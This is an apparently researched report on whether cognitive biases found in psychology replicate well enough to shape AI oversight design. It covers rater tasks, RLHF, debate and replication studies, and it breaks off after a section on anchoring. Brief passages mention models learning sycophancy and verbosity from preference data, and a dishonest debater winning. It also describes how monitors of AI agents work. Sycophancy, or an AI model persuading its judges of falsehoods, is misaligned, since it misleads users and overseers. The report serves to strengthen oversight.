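# Which cognitive biases are replicated well enough to guide the design of AI oversight

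## Where human judgment enters AI oversight, and how a bias is measured

AI oversight means checking what AI systems write and do, so that developers can correct bad behaviour in training and stop it in use. People do much of this checking, and their judgment is subject to cognitive biases, which are systematic shifts caused by something that should not affect it, such as which of two answers appears on the left. Psychologists have described dozens of these biases since the 1970s, and designers of oversight methods often cite them. But when groups of laboratories repeated the original experiments, they reproduced only some of the effects. A designer who guards against every reported bias will spend effort on effects that do not exist, which leaves less for the real ones.

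### Four tasks in which people judge AI

The simplest task for a rater, a person who scores or compares AI outputs, is to score one answer. The rater reads a prompt and a model's reply, then gives the reply a thumbs up or down, a number from 1 to 5, or a point on a scale from 0 to 100. Developers use these scores to compare models or to decide which content counts as harmful. The rater has only a personal sense of what each score means to judge the reply by.

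Choosing between two answers removes some of that difficulty. The rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one, often on a scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early Anthropic interface offered eight steps, which left no room for a tie. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer won. Lambert points out that both answers may be wrong, in which case the rater picks the less wrong one.

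Developers use these choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT's success. They start with a language model that can follow instructions and use the raters' choices to train a reward model, usually a second language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts the reward model until it tends to give the chosen answer a higher number than the rejected one. A later section gives the equation that converts the difference between the two numbers into the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. The original language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

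The reward model predicts raters' choices, which is not quite the same as predicting quality. If raters slightly prefer longer answers, the reward model will score longer answers higher, and the last stage of training will push the language model to give all users longer answers. Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that pass from preference data into finished models, along with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth.

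AI judges, which are language models in the rater's place, now do much of the scoring and comparing, in large part because they cost less. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, says that a human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, that one from a model costs under a cent, and that AI feedback became the default. Developers also use AI judges to evaluate models. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) calls the practice established and cites earlier work in which strong AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. People still label many of the hard items and supply the judgments against which developers check the AI judge, so human biases can enter at both points. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI preference data the reverse. This works as a comparison, but human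 data is still biased, as the list of human biases in his own chapter on data collection shows.

Approving an AI agent's actions is a different job. The agent runs commands, edits files and uses other software, and a reviewer (a person who can accept or reject what the system proposes) decides whether each action goes ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude Code, the company's programming agent, long asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic's August 2026 announcement making automated review the default on several subscription plans. That figure alone does not prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. It does reflect a job in which approval is nearly always right, but the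 rare rejection may matter a great deal.

Some safety plans put a person in the same position with more at stake. In *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), automated filters would watch for suspicious behaviour by AI agents, and a person would confirm any costly response. That person may never have seen the code involved.

Scoring, choosing and approving all assume that the person can tell good from bad. Scalable oversight methods try to let a weaker judge check a more capable AI system. In debate, one of the best known, two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question, a human judge decides which made the better case, and training rewards the winner. Debate assumes that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood (*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, 2025). *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell,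 2019) gives the example of an assistant that helps someone choose a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska side objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The Bali side replies that the express service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska side has no answer. The judge needs no prior knowledge of passport offices to follow this. If both debaters are strong, each will have picked the line of argument most likely to win, so one short exchange is also evidence about how the arguments they left out would have fared.

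### Bias and random error

Raters disagree with one another and with themselves. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an example in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. One rater saw the same exchange three times, a "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. This kind of scatter looks like random error, which developers can reduce by collecting more ratings, but they can't reduce bias that way.

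Suppose an answer deserves 60 points out of 100, but each rater's score is off by chance, typically by 15 points (the standard deviation). Suppose also that something irrelevant, perhaps a confident tone, adds 5 points to every rater's score. A single score is a poor guide, since anything from 50 to 80 would be unremarkable. If developers average the scores of 25 independent raters, the typical chance error shrinks to about 3 points, because it falls with the square root of the number of raters. With 900 raters it is half a point, but the average is close to 65 because averaging does not remove the 5 points added to every score.

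The outcome can be worse when raters choose between answers. Suppose answer A deserves 63 points and answer B deserves 60, with the same scatter in their ratings. Without bias, a single rater picks A about 56% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 raters picks A almost always. Now suppose only B has a confident tone, which raises its score by 5 points. A single rater then picks A 46% of the time, a change that would go unnoticed in a small sample, but the majority of 1,001 raters picks A less than 1% of the time, so the extra raters make the wrong verdict nearly certain. If both answers had the confident tone, it would do no harm here, because only the difference between their scores matters. Similarly, adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores changes none of its predicted preferences. A uniform shift does matter when developers compare scores with a fixed cut-off, for instance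 to decide what is too harmful to show.

Debate theorists also distinguish random error from systematic error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) models the human judge as a source of partly random answers. A debate protocol can compensate for the randomness by sampling the judge often enough, but robustness to systematic error is a separate requirement.

Real ratings do not show which differences come from bias and which from random scatter. Ghafouri and colleagues studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, and split the raters by how often they contradicted themselves. The more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on the 100-point scale, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. So the less consistent raters were not just scattered around the same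 average as the others. This is limited evidence of bias, because nobody knows the correct harm ratings, and because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room for self-contradiction, which could produce some of the pattern without any psychological cause.

### Measuring the size of an effect

To test for a bias, experimenters usually take two groups and vary one thing that should make no difference. One group might see a high number before making an estimate, while the other sees a low number. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. A difference of 3 points with a standard deviation of 15 gives d = 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare effects measured in different units, such as prices and percentages.

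The effect size d is more intuitive when converted to the chance that a random person from the group with the higher average gave a higher answer than a random person from the other group. With no effect, the chance is 50%. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

| Cohen's d | Gap between averages if the spread is 15 points | Chance that the person from the higher group scores higher |
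|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 points | 56% |
| 0.6 | 9 points | 66% |
| 2.0 | 30 points | 92% |

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) follow this convention in *Confirmation bias*, which reports an experiment on people who check a language model's answers. They recruited 192 participants, which they calculated would give them an 85% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 in their main comparison. A small effect may still matter, because a reward model may learn a slight bias that recurs across many thousands of comparisons. The value of d also depends on how much people's ratings vary. If the spread in the table were 30 points instead of 15, a 3-point bias would have a d of only 0.1 but would distort the average rating by the same amount.

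One experiment gives a poor estimate of d. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.4 in either direction, so a true effect of 0.2 can easily come out as zero or as 0.6. An experiment of that size reaches statistical significance only when the measured d is about 0.4 or more, and journals have long preferred significant results, so published effects are often overestimates. A direct replication repeats the study with the same procedure and new participants, which helps, but a small replication has the same wide margin. In a multi-site replication, many laboratories run one agreed protocol, usually written down before anyone collects data, and pool their results. Thirty laboratories with 100 participants each would cut the margin to about 0.07 if the effect were the same everywhere, but it often varies. Variation across sites beyond what chance would produce is called heterogeneity,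 and a lot of it suggests that the effect depends on who takes part or how the session runs. Close agreement among sites is more reassuring, but only for the task they all ran, and reviewing AI output is usually a different task.

### How AI safety work came to rely on bias research

Irving and Askell's essay, which contains the holiday debate, was mainly an appeal for help. It starts from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules, so developers will have to ask people many questions and train on the answers. Some answers will be wrong because people have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and because some questions take more thought than anyone can give them. Different ways of asking will produce different errors. How bad those errors are is a question about people, which Irving and Askell thought machine learning researchers were not equipped to answer alone.

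Irving and Askell worried about debate in particular, because it could amplify either good or bad judgment. A judge who sets a prejudice aside once a debater points it out may reach better verdicts than any judge working alone. But if a judge has strong confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, they may reject the honest debater's corrections, and training will then reward whichever debater plays to the bias. Irving and Askell guessed that debate helps only when judges are above some threshold of ability. They said this was only intuition and that they did not know whether people are above or below it.

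The essay proposed testing this with people in all the roles, including those of the AI debaters. In a prototype game, two players argued over whether a photograph showed a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew and a single pixel revealed by each. The honest player won most of the informal games. In a debate on a question in theoretical computer science, however, the lay judge believed the liar after misunderstanding the question in a way that the honest debater never noticed. That failure owed more to confusion than to any catalogued bias, and letting a judge ask questions throughout a second debate fixed the problem. The essay also poses seven questions for social scientists, including whether training makes better judges and whether teams beat individuals, but not which of the published biases are real.

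Later proposals are more specific about which errors to guard against. AISI's agenda takes its problems on human error from Irving and Askell. AISI wants rating pipelines that keep systematic error out of training, and asks how auditors' judgment suffers when nearly everything they see is harmless. Recchia and colleagues single out confirmation bias and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer with too little regard for evidence against it. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, including Irving, lists biased and context-sensitive judgment first among five bottlenecks in human supervision.

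In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name anchoring (a number seen first pulls a later estimate towards it), context effects (an irrelevant alternative changes which of two options people prefer) and satisficing (people stop searching once something seems good enough). They write that these effects distort the feedback that trains production AI systems. They also concede that researchers have rarely applied research on these effects to the evaluation of open-ended text, so the distortion is a reasonable expectation but not yet a finding.

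Ghafouri and colleagues did examine the rating data, and they add framing and order effects to the list. As evidence for the biases themselves, they rely on older psychology papers, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) for framing and Hogarth and Einhorn (1992) for order. Both papers predate the large multi-site replications of such effects, which came only in the 2010s.

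## What the multi-site replications found overall

Journals prefer significant results, so published effects can be far too large even when every experimenter is honest. Suppose a bias shifts judgments by d = 0.2, and many teams test it with 50 people in each group. About one team in six will get a significant result. If journals print only those results, the average published effect will be about 0.5, two and a half times the true effect. With 500 people in each group, nearly nine teams in ten would reach significance, and the published average would be 0.21. If the bias did not exist, the few studies with 50 people in each group that found a significant effect in the predicted direction by chance would still average 0.47, so the size of a published effect from small studies is a poor guide to whether the effect is real.

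Journals clearly prefer positive results. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, extracted every claim they could test from 200 papers and estimated that 90% of the 3,066 claims were statistically significant. If journals published every small experiment on a modest effect, far fewer of the results would be significant. Researchers can also raise the share by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked.

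### How many effects came back

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, ran the first Many Labs project. They tested 13 effects in one short web browser session with 36 separate samples, totaling 6,344 people. Of the samples, 27 were tested in a laboratory and 9 online, and 25 were in the United States. Ten effects replicated consistently, some at a larger size than in the original study. Another, in which people who imagine meeting a member of another group become more willing to do so, shrank from d = 0.86 to 0.13. The other two, in which a background picture of a flag or of banknotes shifts political attitudes, had effect sizes within 0.03 of zero.

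Ten of the 13 effects replicated, but the organisers had deliberately included some that they already knew to be reliable. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested a broader set of 28 effects, chosen from more than 100 nominations and again short and simple enough to test in a browser. The team split the effects into two half-hour sessions and collected 125 samples totalling 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, with each sample generally taking one of the two sessions. They asked the original authors for materials and advice, and peer reviewers approved the procedures before data collection began.

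Fifteen of the 28 effects were statistically significant in the original direction. Fourteen still passed when the organisers tightened the criterion from p < 0.05 to p < 0.0001, so almost none were borderline, as one would hope with samples this large. The median effect size (d) fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

Individual effects changed by very different amounts, so it would be a mistake to cut every published effect by three quarters. Seven of the 28 effects were larger than in the original study, and nine pointed in the opposite direction. A later reanalysis, *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size* (Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen, 2020), gives most of the effects as correlations. A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and for two equal groups a small r is about half the corresponding d. Two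 of the Many Labs 2 effects had correlations of nearly 0.7, equivalent to a d of 1.8 or more, and nine had correlations within 0.03 of zero. The median describes neither group well, so a designer has to look up the result for the particular bias.

Both projects tested hand-picked effects. The SCORE programme, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, gives a better idea of the ordinary literature. Tyner and colleagues, who ran its replications, started from a random sample of papers published in 62 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018. They completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, though cost and the availability of willing researchers influenced which ones. By the usual criterion, a significant result in the original direction, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The rate was about the same in psychology, at 49.0% of 58 papers. The median correlation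 fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, which corresponds to a fall in d from about 0.5 to 0.2.

Only three of SCORE's claims had several teams running the same protocol, so it was not a multi-site project, and many of its replications used existing data instead of new participants. A single failure in SCORE is therefore limited evidence against an effect. The median replication had 545 participants, and in a simple study of that size a correlation must reach about 0.08 (d of about 0.17) to be significant. A replication of a true effect slightly smaller than that would usually fail. About 6,000 people took each test in the first Many Labs project, which lowers the threshold to a d of about 0.05. A result near zero there rules out nearly any effect large enough to matter, at least for that procedure.

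The figure of "about half" also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got replication rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from pooling the new data with the original data, which includes the original study's inflation in the estimate. The lowest came from asking whether the original estimate fell inside the replication's margin of error, so a real effect that was much smaller than first reported counted as a failure. For oversight, the size of the effect in the new data is more useful than whether it passed either criterion.

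### The dispute over hidden moderators

Some of the original researchers also suggested that a real effect could fail to appear if the replication lacked the right conditions, which the original study happened to have. A feature of the people or the setting that makes an effect stronger or weaker is called a moderator, and critics call it a hidden moderator when nobody had identified it beforehand.

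The flag study is a typical case. Ferguson, Carter and Hassin (2014), who ran the original study, accepted in a published commentary that their result had not replicated, but pointed out that they had run the experiment in 2009, just after Barack Obama took office. Four years later, they argued, the flag may have brought different things to mind. They added that the replication's participants had also seen other questions that mentioned the United States, which might have masked the effect of the picture. In their reply, *Theory Building Through Replication*, Klein and colleagues answered the second point by looking only at the 421 people who saw the flag task first, and found no effect there either. They could not test the first point with their data, because all their sites ran the study in about the same year.

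Schwarz and Strack (2014) argued in *Does Merely Going Through the Same Moves Make for a "Direct" Replication?* that repeating the same steps is not the same as recreating the same psychological conditions. They cited their own experiment on television viewing, in which people report watching more when the answer options run higher. They had built the two answer scales around the German average of 1983, slightly over two hours a day. Americans in 2013 watched about five, so both scales would now look low to them. If so, the effect should have been weaker in the replication and should have varied with local viewing habits. The effect was not weaker, and it varied no more than chance would predict. Klein and colleagues suggested that the old scales may have suited their participants, since most were students, who watch less television than other adults. The exchange illustrates how hard it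 is, even for the people who designed an experiment, to tell in advance which differences matter.

Multi-site data can test more generally whether an effect depends on the setting. If it does, and the settings differ, some sites should find the effect and others should not, so the results should show heterogeneity. In the first Many Labs project, Klein and colleagues found that the effect under study accounted for about 75% of the variation in results and the sample for about 0.5%. It made little difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or inside or outside the United States. In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues found significant heterogeneity in 11 of the 28 effects, but most of those were among the largest effects. Only one of the effects with an average near zero varied significantly between sites.

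Olsson-Collentine and colleagues brought together 68 such analyses from 13 multi-site projects. They measured heterogeneity partly with an index called I²:

I² = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across sites, and σ² is the typical variance from testing a limited number of people at each site. An I² of 0% means that chance alone explains the differences between sites, and an I² of 75% means that three quarters of the observed variance comes from real differences. Heterogeneity was not statistically significant in 48 of the 68 analyses (71%).

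That percentage needs careful interpretation because a non-significant test does not rule out variation between sites. On average, the projects had only a 43% chance of detecting an I² of 25%, but a 90% chance of detecting one of 50%. Also, 76% of the I² estimates were above zero, compared with about 47% expected by chance alone, so some of the effects without significant variation probably do vary a little. I² is also an imperfect measure because it rises with the number of people per site, even if the true effects vary by the same amount.

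The 22 effects in the main group whose average was indistinguishable from zero varied little between sites. Their estimated τ averaged 0.018 and was exactly zero for 14 of them. If hidden moderators were producing these effects at some sites but not others, τ would be much larger. Large effects varied far more, partly for an arithmetical reason that Olsson-Collentine and colleagues illustrate with measurement error. Suppose careless answering and imprecise questions reduce any correlation to 60% of its true value at one site, 70% at another and 80% at a third. A true correlation of 0.5 will then appear as 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, but a true correlation of zero will appear as zero at all three.

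This evidence cannot rule out a moderator that every replication site shares, such as the year, or a flaw in the common protocol. Critics had a good example of possible protocol flaws in the 2015 Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which repeated about 100 published studies, mostly once each, and reproduced 36 of the 97 positive findings it assessed. In 11 cases the original authors had objected to the plan before data collection, and only one of those 11 replicated. *Many Labs 5* (Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues, 2020) repeated 10 of the 11 at several sites, each in two versions. One version followed the 2015 protocol. The other used a protocol revised to meet the objections and then reviewed by experts, including the original authors where they were willing.

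Some revisions were substantial. One study replaced online workers with students at elite universities, the population in the original experiment. Another moved from Italy to the United States so participants could use English materials. A third showed participants a video about affirmative action to make sure they understood the scenarios. Altogether, 13,955 people took part.

| Version of the 10 studies | Median correlation | Statistically significant in the original direction |
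|---|---|---|
| Original publications | 0.37 | 10 |
| 2015 replications | 0.11 | 1 |
| New data, 2015 protocol | 0.04 | 0 |
| New data, expert-revised protocol | 0.05 | 2 |

Expert revision of the protocols raised the correlation by an average of 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the method of analysis, and the margins of error exclude an average gain of more than about 0.05. The two effects that reached significance under the revised protocols were about 70% smaller than in the original papers. Only one of them was significantly stronger than under the old protocol, which could be chance given ten comparisons. Ebersole and colleagues had chosen studies for which a faulty replication was an especially plausible explanation of the earlier failure, so the result is strong evidence against that explanation. Protocols could still matter in other cases, since ten studies are a small sample and the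 revisions could not recreate the conditions of the year when each original study was run.

Designers of oversight can act without settling every such case. Kahneman, whose work with Tversky founded much of the research on bias, argued in *A New Etiquette for Replication* (2014) that replicators should consult the original authors, because the wording of instructions, and even the font, can affect behaviour in these experiments. But if an effect appears only with one wording or under one president, nobody can predict whether it will appear among raters who follow a developer's own instructions next year. Such an effect may deserve a test in the developer's pipeline, but it does not justify redesigning the pipeline before that test.

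### What a direct replication leaves open

The multi-site projects deliberately used the same materials at every site. Their low heterogeneity means that the effects varied little across people and places, but it gives a designer little evidence about whether they would hold for a different task. An effect could replicate at every site and still depend on the particular question asked. Most participants were also students, so it is somewhat uncertain whether the results apply to paid raters and specialist reviewers.

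Monin and Oppenheimer, in *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling* (2014), questioned how far a successful replication of their own experiment generalizes. In the experiment, people imagined walking into a casino and seeing a man roll three dice. They guessed that he had been rolling for longer if all three dice came up six than if he got two sixes and a three. The effect was significant in 30 of the 36 Many Labs samples. Monin and Oppenheimer said this made them confident about the effect for a man who rolls three sixes, but not for other dice, lotteries or horse races. They had more faith in another of their studies, which used 16 different situations in a single laboratory. The effect varied in strength across situations and was absent from a few, but it held overall.

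By their count, nine of the 12 other effects in the project rested on a single story or set of materials. The organisers agreed that they had tested only one version of each effect. This matters for AI oversight because raters see thousands of different prompts and answers. A bias that appears only with one carefully built story may affect very few of them, but one that appears across many stories could affect a large share of the training data.

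Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing hypothesis tests*, measured how much the choice of materials can affect results. Fifteen research teams each designed their own tests of the same five hypotheses, which concerned moral judgment, negotiation and implicit cognition (mental associations that people do not consciously report). The organisers then randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants among the teams' versions. For four of the five hypotheses, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions. Even the hypothesis with the narrowest spread had estimates ranging from d = −0.37 to 0.26. The teams' skill explained almost none of the variation in results. Across all versions combined, the evidence supported two of the five hypotheses.

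Participants from the same pool gave opposite results on the same idea depending on who had written the questions, whereas swapping one sample for another had barely changed the results in Many Labs. The comparison is rough, because Landy and colleagues were not testing a list of famous biases, and a very large effect can shrink a lot without changing direction. Still, it suggests that a bias found in a laboratory puzzle is less likely to hold when the task changes to reviewing AI answers than when the same puzzle is given to people in another country. Ordinary meta-analyses in psychology, which combine studies with differing procedures, are consistent with this. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues cite two large reviews of them in which the typical heterogeneity was high.

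Replication also doesn't show why an effect occurs. If the original procedure contained a confound, a second difference between the groups that could produce the result, a direct replication repeats it. For example, people might give higher estimates after seeing a high number because the number distorts their thinking, or because they reasonably take it as a hint. Both explanations predict the same result in a direct replication, but they require different defences. Telling raters that the number is random should stop them from taking it as a hint, but may not stop it from distorting their thinking.

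### Four tests for a bias

Before oversight designers guard against a bias, they should check whether it has replicated at many sites. A single successful replication is reassuring, but its estimate has a wide margin of error. A bias known only from its original small studies has roughly even odds of replicating at best, if it resembles the average SCORE paper. Designers can also drop a bias with some confidence when its pooled effect across many sites is close to zero and no site's result differs much from the others.

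The bias must also be large enough to matter, judged by its size in the replications and not in the original paper. Whether it is large enough depends on the differences in quality that raters have to detect, so no single value of d can serve as the threshold. A shift of d = 0.1 will rarely change a choice between a good answer and a terrible one, but it can change a choice between two that are almost equally good. How often the trigger occurs matters as well. A modest preference for the first answer shown can affect every comparison, while a larger effect of some rare phrase may hardly show up in training.

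The effect should also be stable when the procedure changes. Good evidence would be an experiment with many different items, or separate experiments that vary the wording, the response scale and the subject matter. If the effect's direction depends on such details, a correction that helps with one set of prompts may do harm with another.

The last test is whether anyone has shown the bias in a task like reviewing AI output. Most of the Many Labs tasks take a minute or two and ask for one judgment about a short invented scenario. A rater may read long answers for hours, follow written guidelines and receive feedback, and a reviewer may approve hundreds of harmless commands in a row. Practice could weaken a bias, and fatigue or routine could strengthen it. Experiments on AI review test these conditions directly, but they are recent and each is usually the work of one team, so a bias can pass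 this test on results that nobody has yet tried to replicate. A bias that passes the other three tests but has no evidence from AI review is a good candidate for a trial with a developer's own raters.

All of this evidence comes from studies of people, and by itself it doesn't show whether AI judges have the same biases. A language model learns from human writing and often from human ratings, so it may pick up a human bias, but it may also lack that bias or have one that people do not share. A d measured on students in 36 countries therefore can't be used to estimate a model's bias. Developers can measure that separately, at little expense, by giving an AI judge the same answers many times with one irrelevant detail changed.

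## Anchoring: how a number seen first shifts a later estimate

Anchoring, in which a number seen first shifts a later estimate, produced some of the largest effects in the first Many Labs project. Many Labs 2 tested another version of anchoring and found almost no effect. Raters often see a number before giving their own, such as a colleague's score or the starting position of a slider, so a designer needs to know which kinds of number affect judgments.

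### The procedure and its replication

Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration of anchoring in 1974. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Typical answers were 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed a standard procedure for measuring anchoring. A calibration group first estimated 15 quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi, without seeing any number. For each quantity, the 15th percentile of those estimates became the low anchor and the 85th percentile the high anchor. Other students then judged whether the true value was above or below one of the anchors, gave their own estimate, and said how confident they were. The calibration group's median for the Mississippi was 800 miles. The median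 was 300 miles among students who had considered an anchor of 70 miles, and 1,500 among those who had considered 2,000. These last two medians differed by 1,200 miles, which is 62% of the 1,930-mile difference between the anchors.

Klein and colleagues repeated four of the 15 questions in the first Many Labs project, with more than 5,200 people answering each. They changed one step of the procedure by telling people whether the quantity was above or below the anchor, rather than asking them, before they gave an estimate.

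| Question | Low group told | High group told | Average, low group | Average, high group | Shift as share of anchor gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | more than 100 | fewer than 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 47% | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | more than 2,000 | less than 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 52% | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | more than 200,000 | fewer than 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 41% | 1.79 |
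| San Francisco to New York (miles) | more than 1,500 | less than 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 25% | 1.17 |

All four effects were significant in all 36 samples. Their size varied, most of all for Chicago, where real differences between sites accounted for about 91% of the observed variance. Klein and colleagues suggested that people at some sites knew more about Chicago or Everest than people at others.

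On the births question, the low group's average estimate was less than a third of the true figure of about 10,300 a day, and the high group's was 2.6 times the true figure. Dividing the difference of 23,500 births between the two averages by the d of 2.42 gives a standard deviation of about 9,700 within the groups. If the estimates followed bell curves, a random person from the high group would give a larger estimate than a random person from the low group about 96% of the time.

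### Why the replication exceeded the original

The original effect that Klein and colleagues list, d = 0.93, is not comparable with their own four effects, which are all much larger. The original report lacked the detail needed to calculate an effect for each question, so 0.93 comes from an average correlation across all 15 questions, in what Klein and colleagues describe as a test-retest design. The replication compared separate groups on single questions.

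The anchors shifted the raw estimates further in the original study, where the median estimates for births were 1,000 and 40,000, than in Many Labs, even though d was larger in Many Labs. This compares medians with averages, which are not quite the same, but the difference is large. The change in procedure probably explains some of this mismatch. Someone who has just learned that the number is below 50,000 will not answer 200,000, and removing such guesses reduces the spread within the group, which raises d.

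The change also makes the result harder to call a bias. Taken literally, the bounds should not have moved the groups' estimates apart. "Fewer than 50,000" rules out only high answers, so it could only lower an estimate. But people expect a volunteered bound to be reasonably near the truth, since nobody would normally mention that Everest is under 45,500 feet. Moving towards the bound is then a sensible use of evidence, and it misleads people only because the experimenters chose unhelpful bounds. The original question, "more or less than 50,000?", hints at the same thing less openly. So a d of 2.42 measures how far people's estimates move, but not how much of that movement is irrational.

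The distinction matters less for oversight than it might seem. A second rater may have good reason to move towards the first rater's score, but a developer who pays for a second opinion wants an independent one.

### Numbers in the background

The version that failed used an incidental anchor, a number that merely happens to be nearby. It came from a 2008 study by Critcher and Gilovich, who asked 207 people what share of a new phone's sales would be in the United States rather than Europe. The average answer was 58.1% when the phone was called the P97 and 51.9% when it was called the P17 (d = 0.30).

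In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues put the question to 6,826 people and got averages of 49.87% and 48.98%. The d was 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero and excluded anything above 0.09. The original experiment had used paper, because its designers worried that the digits on a keyboard might act as anchors themselves. Klein and colleagues therefore ran the paper version at 11 sites with 1,112 people, and there the P97 group gave very slightly lower answers. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a blog post on the same claim, points to a 2020 meta-analysis and new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues that reached the same conclusion. (Background cues other than numbers have their own record of failed replications, which a later section covers.)

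The Everest question differs from the phone example in that its anchor is on the same scale as the answer and people have to consider it as a possible answer. The 97 in the phone's name is not a percentage of sales, and nobody asked participants to consider it as one. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects, supports this distinction. It found a large average effect, equivalent to a d of about 0.8, that remained large after corrections for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent for incidental numbers and for anchors from a different dimension than the answer.

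The same meta-analysis reports smaller or null effects for random numbers, even when people compared them with the answer. Results for prices are also mixed. In 2003 Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would pay an amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number for various goods, and students with higher digits then offered more. Later experimenters who rolled dice in front of participants found no effect. Maniadis, in *2001 anchoring in economics*, summarises a meta-analysis of 53 studies of prices, in which anchoring was moderate overall, weaker than in the early reports, and stronger when the anchor was not random. We would expect this if much of anchoring comes from treating the number as a hint, but that does not explain why the wheel of fortune worked.

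A designer can therefore ignore most of the numbers on a rater's screen. An item number ending in 97 should not raise a score out of 100, but a colleague's score of 97 for the same answer could well do so, because it is on the scale the rater is using and looks informative.

### What happens in the mind

The oldest explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. People start from the anchor, realize it is wrong, and move away from it in steps until they reach a plausible value. Because they stop at the first one, their estimate falls on the anchor's side of the plausible range. For example, someone asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from water's, 0°C, knowing that vodka's is lower, and not go low enough. Epley and Gilovich, in *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), argued that people adjust this way from numbers they think of themselves, but not from uncertain numbers that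 somebody else supplies.

The usual explanation for anchoring on supplied numbers was selective accessibility. People asked whether Everest is higher or lower than 45,500 feet first consider that it might be about that high, which brings to mind facts that fit, such as climbers needing oxygen. Those facts are still fresh when they make their own estimate. People asked about 2,000 feet have different facts in mind.

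Both selective accessibility and insufficient adjustment have done badly in recent tests. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) cite a failed replication of a key result behind selective accessibility and consider that model falsified. They then tested the insufficient adjustment model. If people move steadily in one direction away from the anchor, those with less time should end up closer to it. In four preregistered studies with 898 people in total, time limits did not strengthen anchoring.

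The first of the four studies is weaker evidence than the other three because its time limit didn't make participants spend much less time on each question. Participants estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was half or twice the true length, and some had about two minutes to finish 30 rivers. Anchoring was very strong with and without the time limit. But the group with the limit mostly answered only 12 to 17 rivers, so they spent about as long on each one as the other group did, and they reported no more time pressure. The other three studies limited the time for each item, and one of them used questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman. None found that time affected anchoring. These results count against the idea that people are still adjusting away from the anchor when they run out of time, but people may still stop adjusting too early whether or not they have time left.

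Other researchers think an anchor distorts how people use the answer scale rather than what they believe. A weight of 1,000 pounds may seem reasonable for a giraffe, but it sounds enormous to someone who has just considered 15 pounds. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) describes this account and adds another, in which uncertain people avoid extreme answers and so do not move far enough from the anchor. Researchers have not settled on a single account, and several may be true of different tasks.

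The cause of anchoring matters for how rating tasks are designed. If raters ran out of time to adjust, working more slowly would help, but the evidence suggests it will not. If a number distorts only how raters use the scale, a rater who has seen a low score may still know which of two answers is better, so choosing between answers would be safer than scoring them. Röseler and colleagues found limited support for this in a laboratory study, where anchoring disappeared when people chose between two options, in this case whether a grid held more b's or d's. Because this was a single study of a perceptual task, the method should be tested with AI answers before anyone relies on it.

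### Experts, and why raters cannot be screened

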